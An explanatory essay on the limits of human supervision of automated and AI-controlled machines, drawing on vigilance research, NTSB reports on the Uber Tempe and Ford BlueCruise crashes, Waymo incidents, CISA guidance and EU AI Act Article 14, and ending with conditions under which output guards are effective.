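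In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot watched while another flew, and had to call out as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude, a routine task on every flight.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all of them. But they did no worse at the end of a flight segment than at the beginning. They rarely watched for more than a few minutes without interruption, because they also had to talk to air traffic control and operate the aircraft's systems. These interruptions also led to missed callouts. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were free to watch, but only 42% when they were busy with something else.

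The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. In 36% of their answers, the pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight. During the approach, which has natural pauses, they seemed to save these thoughts for moments when no callout was due. The arrival phase has no such pauses, but their minds wandered anyway, and they missed callouts.

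The study found no decline, but it could easily have missed a modest one, because segments lasted only about 16 minutes and there were fewer than 50 callouts to compare at each stage. Laboratory declines often appear within 15 minutes, so one could have started to show in that time. The 25% figure may overstate the danger in a real cockpit, since the other pilot had been told not to help.

Still, the results suggest that experience does not solve the problem. These pilots knew that researchers were watching them and that the events they were listening and looking for would come several times in each segment. A supervisor waiting for an AI controller's one mistake in 10,000 actions has a harder task, because they don't know when it will come. There is little long-term evidence on people doing that job, partly because failures that nobody notices go unrecorded unless they end in a crash. *The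 vigilance decrement* urges caution in applying laboratory results to real work, but assuming that professionals will do much better calls for equal caution.

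## What happened when software checks and human supervisors failed in the same crash?

In three US road crashes, one in 2018 and two in 2024, neither the software checks nor the human supervisor prevented the collision, and four people died in total. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, could reconstruct all three in detail because the cars had recorded what their software detected and where the person behind the wheel was looking.

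### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. A safety driver, whose job was to supervise the software and take over in an emergency, sat behind the wheel.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

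| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
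| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would keep going. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving. It then predicted her path from the new category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers.

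At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so gentle braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver could take over, but the car gave her no warning. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car swerve or brake violently for no reason.

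Uber had programmed the car to brake hard after the pause only if that could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the pause would not have prevented the collision. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared, and capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained. Even if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

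The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, the closest thing it had to an independent guard. They switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

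These results may be too favourable, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The system was also meant to respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling just over that speed when the brakes would have acted.

The safety driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. According to phone records, it was streaming a television show. Video shows that she looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and looked up with about 1 second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber provided for reporting problems, but its records show no input from her in the 19 minutes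 before the crash.

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

| Safeguard in Tempe | What it needed | Why it did not prevent the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Normal path planning | A stable classification, or a memory of the object's movement | The classification kept changing, which erased the memory |
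| Uber's emergency braking | A collision that limited braking could still prevent after a one-second pause | The software recognised the danger too late |
| Volvo's warning and emergency brakes | To be switched on | They were off while Uber's software drove |
| Safety driver | Eyes on the road | She looked up about 1 second before the impact |
| Second person in the car | To be there | Uber had removed the role |
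| Company checks on safety drivers | Someone to review the in-car video | Uber rarely reviewed it |

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and Arizona for not supervising the tests properly. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did also contributed to the crash, and drugs may have impaired her judgement.

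Uber then changed most of the items in the table. Its new software kept an object's history after reclassifying it and braked hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car, and began checking safety drivers' attention in real time. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune. That estimate is plausible because the old software had detected Herzberg even earlier, but Uber made it already knowing the details of the crash.

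### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

BlueCruise is Ford's system for hands-free driving on approved highways. It combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. The driver still has to watch the road and deal with anything the system misses. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes, eight days apart, in which Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night.

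On 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary Hyundai, whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help. The impact killed the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. In both cities, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before the crash.

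### Why the cars did not slow down

The lane-centring system worked normally in both crashes. It is designed to keep the car in its lane, so it steered straight towards the stationary vehicle.

Above 65 mph, Ford had programmed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking in fast traffic. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention this limit.

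Automatic emergency braking, the guard in this design, could operate at any highway speed, but it acted only when the combined camera and radar data indicated a threat with a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, these data first showed the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before the impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. The camera never identified a threat. Even full braking then would have reduced the speed only to about 61 mph. The system requested a warning for the driver only in the last 0.2 seconds before the impact.

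The equivalent recorder in the San Antonio car saved nothing about the crash. Other records show that emergency braking was switched on but did not activate.

The same model had done well in safety tests. However, the emergency braking tests with a stationary car went no faster than 25 mph in the United States and 50 mph in Europe, so a good result was little evidence of how the car would perform at 72 mph. A new US standard, which most new vehicles must meet by September 2029, requires cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to start braking at speeds of up to 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB estimated that if the San Antonio car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. According to a study the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than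 1% at 39 mph.

Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to prevent. BlueCruise allowed speeds up to 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel. An optional setting tied the cruise speed to the posted limit, but drivers could leave it off or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. Investigators inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going 27 mph over the limit. Even if Ford had made the setting compulsory, the driver could have chosen 65 mph in the 45 mph work zone.

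### What the driver cameras registered

Both cars had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes. It issued a warning when the driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver spent four seconds looking at the central touchscreen. He had been following directions to a charging station. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and looked back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. No single look away was long enough to trigger a warning, and the system classified him as attentive.

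He had already received camera-triggered warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Each warning stopped when he looked up, but he then looked away again, so the warnings did not keep him supervising the car.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the impact. A photograph taken two seconds before the impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later tested the system with a driver seated in a similar position in the same model. When he looked at a phone held there, the system always classified him as looking through the windshield. The camera faced the driver, so it could not detect something blocking the view ahead.

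The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking. Investigators used a hospital test to estimate her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. Cannabis may have added to her impairment. Ford had designed the camera to detect distraction but not impairment, and its separate system for detecting drowsiness worked only when the driver was steering. Congress had told regulators to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology to prevent impaired driving, but they had not done so by the time of the report.

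Police found no signs that the San Antonio driver was intoxicated. But the Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3, which may explain why he had stopped in the lane.

The San Antonio crash is better evidence of how supervision fails than the Philadelphia crash, because the San Antonio driver was sober and, according to investigators, understood the system's limits. Someone as drunk as the Philadelphia driver might well have crashed an ordinary car.

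Driver-monitoring cameras could be stricter. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers after they look away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The total resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so this rule would have triggered a warning. That warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, given what happened after the earlier ones. Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

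A camera still checks attention better than the older method, which measures whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In a later study of ordinary driving with such systems, drivers received a warning every 3.2 miles on average to put their hands back on the wheel.

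| Safeguard in the Fords | What it needed | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | Visible lane markings | Kept the car in the blocked lane | Kept the car in the blocked lane |
| Cruise control | A speed of 65 mph or less, and sensors that recognised the obstacle | Car was doing 75 mph | Car was doing 72 mph |
| Emergency braking | Top confidence from the camera and radar | Did not activate | Confidence was 0 |
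| Speed-limit setting | A driver who turned it on and chose a small tolerance | Status unknown, but could have allowed 75 mph | Probably off |
| Driver camera | An unbroken five-second look away from the road | Brief glances at the road reset the timer | Could not tell a phone from the road |
| Driver | Attention and sobriety | Was looking at the touchscreen | Was drunk and probably using a phone |

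### Ford's explanation and the board's findings

Ford told investigators that false detections become more likely at long range, that it had balanced this risk against the need to brake, and that its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry. It also said it did not expect current emergency braking systems that use cameras and radar to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

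The NTSB largely accepted this account of the sensors, and agreed that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' emergency braking could handle. That makes it harder to justify letting the cars travel so fast while relying on drivers to avoid crashes that emergency braking can't prevent. The board criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, exceed the speed limit by so much and go hands-free in work zones with reduced speed limits. It asked Ford to correct the speed and braking settings and improve the driver camera in new vehicles. It also praised some of Ford's choices, such as limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways.

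As in Tempe, the board named the driver's failure as the probable cause of each crash and listed the technology among the contributing factors. That order fits the last few seconds before each crash, but it can mislead readers about what to fix. The laboratory evidence on attention suggests that some drivers will always look away when the car seems to be driving well. Ford and Uber could not prevent every lapse, but they could limit the harm that lapses caused.

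### How each safeguard relied on another

In the Tempe crash, the safeguards explicitly relied on one another. Uber's software could hold back from braking because a safety driver was supposed to take over, and Volvo's automatic braking was off because Uber's software was in charge. The safety driver was watching television in a car that had driven her around the same route dozens of times, and the colleague who might have objected no longer rode with her.

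Ford relied on the driver less directly. Its stated reason for restricting the cruise control was false alarms, not the presence of a driver. But a restriction that makes the car ignore stopped vehicles at 75 mph is acceptable only if something else will respond to them, and Ford assigned that job to the driver in the manual. The camera was meant to keep him attentive, but it counted a 0.2-second glance as attention. Emergency braking was the last resort, but its certainty threshold was so high that it did not activate.

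Each of these choices had a sensible reason. A car that brakes hard at 75 mph for a bridge may cause a crash, and a warning every time someone checks a map would be maddening. The mistake was to assume that each safeguard would be backed up by another, without testing whether they would work together in the same emergency.

The conditions also made several safeguards likely to fail at once. In both Ford crashes, a vehicle had stopped in a highway lane at night, which drivers do not expect and Ford's sensors were poor at detecting. Adding a human supervisor to a software check therefore gives less protection than you would expect from their separate success rates, as does combining two software checks that perform poorly in the same situations.

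### The rescues that nobody counted

Reports on these three crashes can show how the safeguards fail, but not how often, because investigators examine the cases in which everything failed, not the journeys on which emergency braking stopped a car or a driver looked up in time.

Uber's records could miss cases where a safety driver prevented a crash. Its test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, before Herzberg's death. In the 18 months before the crash, the whole fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents while the software was driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the others, a safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The log lists this as a crash, although the safety driver may have prevented a much worse one. If the road beside the test car had been empty, the rescue might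 not have appeared in the log.

US regulators require manufacturers to report serious crashes involving systems like Ford's BlueCruise, but the NTSB concluded that the database of these reports probably misses many crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars may crash more often or drive more miles with the system on, but Tesla may also learn of more crashes because its cars send it crash data automatically.

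In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. Partial automation, in which the car steers itself under a driver's supervision, did not lower the crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

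To calculate a crash rate for BlueCruise or its competitors, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive with each system switched on. The NTSB asked regulators in 2017 to make manufacturers report those miles. It closed the request in 2026 because regulators had not acted adequately. In its place, the NTSB requested better crash recorders, without mentioning miles.

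## When can a human supervisor still help?

In the Tempe and Ford crashes, a person had to watch a car continuously and take over within seconds. Companies can also have supervisors approve each action beforehand, answer when the machine requests help, or review its behaviour afterwards. Manheim and Homewood argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that a company should explain how its chosen method of supervision would deal with each risk, because having a person involved does not prove that anyone is in control.

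| Role | Time available | Information needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | As long as the machine can safely wait | What the action will do, and the current state | The person approves out of habit |
| Watching continuously | Whatever remains before harm becomes unavoidable | A live view, and knowledge of what the machine should be doing | The person notices too late |
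| Answering requests | As long as the machine can stay in a safe state | A clear view of whatever the machine is unsure about | The machine sends no request, or the person gives a wrong answer |
| Reviewing afterwards | Days or months | Full records, including near misses | The harm has already happened, or the reviewers miss a cause |

Approval gives the supervisor the most control, because nothing happens until they agree, but it takes a lot of work. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and each action takes ten seconds to check, the supervisor spends an average of nearly 28 hours checking actions to find one dangerous one. Manheim and Homewood warn that people who routinely approve a computer's decisions may provide only a "veneer of human oversight". Approval therefore works better for a few actions with serious consequences, such as opening the water plant's drain valve, than for every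 dose of chlorine.

A supervisor who answers requests does not have to stay alert for a rare fault, but the machine has to wait safely for the answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

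The failure was the agent's wrong answer, since the car had asked the right question and could have waited longer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, so a person at the wheel might not have done better. A second agent could have checked the answer with a short delay.

A machine can also request help only with problems it detects, so a car whose software has missed a pedestrian will not alert the driver to that person. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examines silent failures, in which a car's world model does not match the actual hazard and the driver gets no request to take over.

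Review has no such deadline, and one correction can fix a whole fleet. After Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in 2025, the company identified a software fault and updated the cars on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. But School Bus Fleet reports that the violations continued, and the Austin incident happened almost two months after the update, which could not have corrected a remote agent's mistake.

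### How much time does a person need?

A supervisor who watches continuously can prevent harm only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until it is too late

A supervisor has to intervene early enough for the machine to respond before harm occurs. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead would hit it in 5 seconds. If the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, the driver has to brake within 3.3 seconds.

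Driving experiments usually measure all four steps together. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of these experiments, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds, which would leave the driver 0.6 seconds to spare.

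The average is a poor safety limit because many drivers are slower, but that paper treats it as roughly the minimum time a driver needs. The measurement also starts with a warning, and without one the driver has to notice the hazard first. The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio did not react to a car that had been in clear view for about 12 seconds.

Researchers disagree about how early a warning should come. According to *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance*, earlier studies compared warnings of 5 to 8 seconds, and some favoured the longer ones. But in the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane.

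A slow chemical process gives people much more time. In the water plant with the stuck sensor, the eighth dose of chlorine takes the tank over the limit 70 minutes after the first. If a running-total rule alerts the supervisor at the fifth dose, they have 30 minutes to act.

Understanding the problem could take most of that time. A supervisor called away from other work might need the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators took to get a feel for their plant. But they can stop the pumps before investigating, because the tank is then at 3 mg/L and is safe to leave at that level. They also need information that does not come from the faulty sensor, such as a hand test of the water. If they check only the control screen, they will see a low chlorine reading and may let the dosing continue.

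A supervisor may have almost no time to stop a robot arm. A hand moving at 1 metre per second reaches a worker half a metre away in half a second. Reaction times for drivers may not apply to people who supervise robots, but even someone five times as fast as the average driver would react too late. At that speed, a conventional guard has to stop the arm, though the supervisor can still help earlier, for instance by refusing to start it while someone is within reach. At 0.1 metres per second, the hand would take 5 seconds, which gives an attentive person a reasonable chance of pressing the stop button.

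Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of how well supervision works:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of the machine's behaviour that someone checks, detection is the share of problems they notice, and remediation is the share of those they can fix. A supervisor who watches half of a fleet's operation, notices 80% of the problems and corrects half of those in time prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, of the harm. For the fast robot arm, remediation is close to zero, so better training or a better screen would prevent little additional harm.

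### Do remedies for inattention work?

Cameras and reminders can keep people looking in the right direction, but that is not always enough. In the Volvo test-track experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but some still did not realise the car would not avoid the obstacle.

A display that shows what the car is about to do addresses this problem more directly. *From Awareness to Intent* cites research in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windshield improved drivers' responses to silent failures. If the projected path runs straight through a stationary car, the driver can tell that the software has not planned to avoid it. The driver still has to be looking, so the display would work best with an attention camera.

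Under shared control, the person and the automation steer at the same time. This should slow the loss of skill, because the person keeps practising. It might also keep them more aware of what the car is doing, although the Volvo result shows that hands on the wheel do not guarantee a timely response. Extra tasks can distract people, as happened with the Boeing 747 pilots.

Another remedy is to plant test faults. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. For an AI-controlled machine, the company would put the faults in a simulator or among the actions awaiting approval, never in a moving machine. If a supervisor catches 80 of 100 planted faults, the company can be about 95% confident that the true detection rate for such faults is between 71% and 87%. If real faults occur once a year, collecting 100 of them would take a century.

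Planted faults may also make supervisors more ready to intervene, since people tend to respond about as often as they expect a signal, but supervisors would probably then intervene more often when nothing is wrong. The test measures only how well they catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, so a good score is weak evidence that they will catch unfamiliar ones.

Breaks helped in Mackworth's experiments, which gives some support for shorter watches. But a supervisor who needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand the state of a plant would spend much of a half-hour watch catching up. Overlapping shifts would help but require more staff. Breaks also would not reduce complacency, because a rested supervisor has just as much reason to trust a machine that has run perfectly for months.

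Reducing false alarms helps, but the reduction may have to be very large. Suppose an alarm system is as accurate as the supervisor in the earlier example, so only one alarm in 126 is warranted. If engineers removed half of the false alarms, about one in 63 would be warranted, and people would still learn to ignore them. For half of the alarms to be warranted, engineers would have to remove more than 99% of the false ones without losing any real ones.

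The case for planted faults, shorter watches and fewer alarms rests mostly on laboratory findings and reasoning. Trials with supervisors of AI-controlled machines would be much better evidence, especially if they lasted for months and included rare, unannounced faults.

### Official advice for power stations and water plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power stations and water plants. The document, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

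The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can be unreliable and invent information. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. Where an AI is changing the control logic, they want points where a person can intervene. But they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

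This warning is a reason not to rely mainly on operators for protection against fast problems. The advice is consistent only if conventional software handles fast problems and people make the decisions that can wait. In the water plant, a language model could propose doses, and conventional software could refuse any that exceeded the budget. After a refusal, the software could hold the pumps until someone had tested the water. The language model would make no safety decisions, and the operator would not have to notice the problem unprompted.

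The agencies recommend most of this arrangement, including safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses, as an operator with a stuck chlorine sensor would need to do.

The document is less helpful for judging whether a particular operator can do the job. It does not specify how much time an operator should have or what share of faults they should catch, so a company could put someone in front of a screen and call that an intervention point. It does tell companies to compare false alarms with the base rate of real problems, which would show that many plans are unrealistic.

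The agencies also seem too optimistic that human oversight will maintain operators' skills. They warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment by hand, yet list keeping people trained as a benefit of oversight. Approving recommendations or watching a screen gives little practice at manual control. Operators would need regular simulator time or planned periods of running the plant themselves.

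### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, detect malfunctions, override the system's output and stop it in a safe state.

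The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements. They now apply from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under certain EU product safety laws, such as lifts.

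A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The 2026 regulation took factory robots and other machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

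Article 14 addresses the right problems, but some of its remedies are weak. A stop button helps only if someone can press it in time and the machine has a safe state to stop in. Awareness of automation bias alone is unlikely to be enough, given how the Volvo drivers behaved after being told to supervise the car. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no test for it, such as a minimum detection rate.

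For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 usually requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for physical machines. A similar check might have caught the mistake in Austin if the second agent had not known the first one's answer.

### Blame without control

A common objection to human supervision is that a supervisor without enough time or authority mainly absorbs blame. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can protect a company and its technology by taking the blame for failures the operator had little power to prevent. University of York researchers raise a related concern that doctors who use AI advice could become "liability sinks" for the system's mistakes.

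Blaming a supervisor for failing at an impossible task is unfair, and it can also make machines more dangerous. If investigators and courts concentrate on the person who failed to react, the company has less reason to fix the design that made the task impossible, and the next supervisor is given the same task.

The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite its weak oversight. But she was not only a scapegoat, because she had a brake, a steering wheel and full authority to use them. She did fail, and Uber should have expected that failure.

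Human supervisors can still help mainly because they know context that no rule contains. Manheim and Homewood point out that automatic limits are sufficient only if designers can formally describe the system and the situations in which the limits apply. Where they cannot, the system needs some human judgement. For example, an operator may know that a contractor is working inside a tank that the control system lists as empty. No guard would block the command to fill that tank unless someone had entered the contractor's presence into the data it checks.

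The operator's knowledge helps only if they learn of the command in time to stop the tank from filling. That knowledge is therefore a reason to have people approve plans or answer questions when the machine can wait, but not to make someone responsible for stopping a robot arm in half a second. Before relying on a supervisor, a company should test whether an alert, trained person with the same screen and controls can usually prevent the harm. If they cannot, the company should change the job and not count the person as a safeguard.

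### Cars with nobody watching

Waymo's driverless cars offer evidence on whether a machine needs a human to watch it continuously. Waymo calculates that, through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in 3.77 per million miles, so its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes. They also had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes was 96% for collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end collisions.

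Waymo did this analysis itself, and its choices affect the result. For instance, it raised the human crash rate because drivers do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. This correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report all of its own. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer.

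The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion in an outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The institute still had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo provided voluntarily.

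These results are strong evidence that a car can be safer than ordinary human drivers without anyone watching it continuously. They apply to the conditions in which Waymo collected the data, so a robot arm or a chemical plant would need separate evidence. The company's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

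The comparison also does not show whether a human supervisor would make Waymo's cars even safer, because it compares them with human drivers rather than with supervised Waymo cars. IIHS attributed 89 police-reportable crashes to Waymo vehicles, 25 of which happened under human supervision. Judging whether supervision helped would also require the number of supervised miles and a comparison of the roads.

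Waymo has also kept people in other roles. One of its cars was already braking when it hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. No remote agent could have reacted fast enough to prevent the collision, but according to the NTSB, an agent then called emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

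## Under what conditions is output checking effective?

When no person can react in time, protection has to come from the guard or from the design of the task itself. A designer can judge in advance whether a guard is likely to work by asking six questions:

1. Can engineers define the hazard in measurable quantities?
2. Can the guard measure those quantities without trusting the AI?
3. Does the danger show before it is too late to act?
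4. Does the machine have a safe state or a working fallback?
5. Does every command pass through the guard?
6. Are false interventions rare enough that people leave the guard on?

The designer has to check these conditions for each hazard separately, because a machine can meet them for one hazard but not another. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends a log with a row for every intolerable hazard that records what detects it, what the machine falls back on, and which test checks the protection.

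### Why each condition is necessary

Output checking is effective when the hazard is measurable, because a guard can only enforce a rule that someone has written. Once experts have written and checked the rules, software can enforce them well. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a guard called Safety Chip that kept a four-legged robot safe as the number of rules grew. The same planner did not stay safe when the rules were in its prompt instead.

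Output checks are poorly suited to many household hazards because nobody can list every dangerous action. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the robotics researcher George Pappas points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. If everyone in the kitchen wore tags that gave the exact position of their hands, engineers could forbid pouring near a hand, but the robot could still pour the water over a plugged-in toaster or into a fish tank. The check would miss these unlisted hazards even with perfect sensors and plenty of time to stop the robot.

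**The guard needs measurements that are independent of the AI's**, because if it relies on the AI's perception, the same mistake can make both fail. For example, engineers can use distance and speed to define when a pedestrian about to step off a kerb is a hazard, and a slow car can brake in time, but the guard needs learned perception to tell the pedestrian from a lamp post. It could instead use plain radar and brake for everything at the kerb, but then it would fail the sixth test instead of the second.

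An output check is effective only if the system can respond before harm occurs. Suppose a light curtain detects any hand that reaches towards a factory press, and the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.4 metres in that time. If the curtain is only 0.25 metres from the press, it detects the hand, but the press stops too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers give every runtime check a response deadline as well as a threshold.

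Output checking needs **a safe state or fallback** because a guard that rejects a command has to put something in its place. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the power does not work for a walking humanoid because it would fall. ISO, the international standards body, is still drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced.

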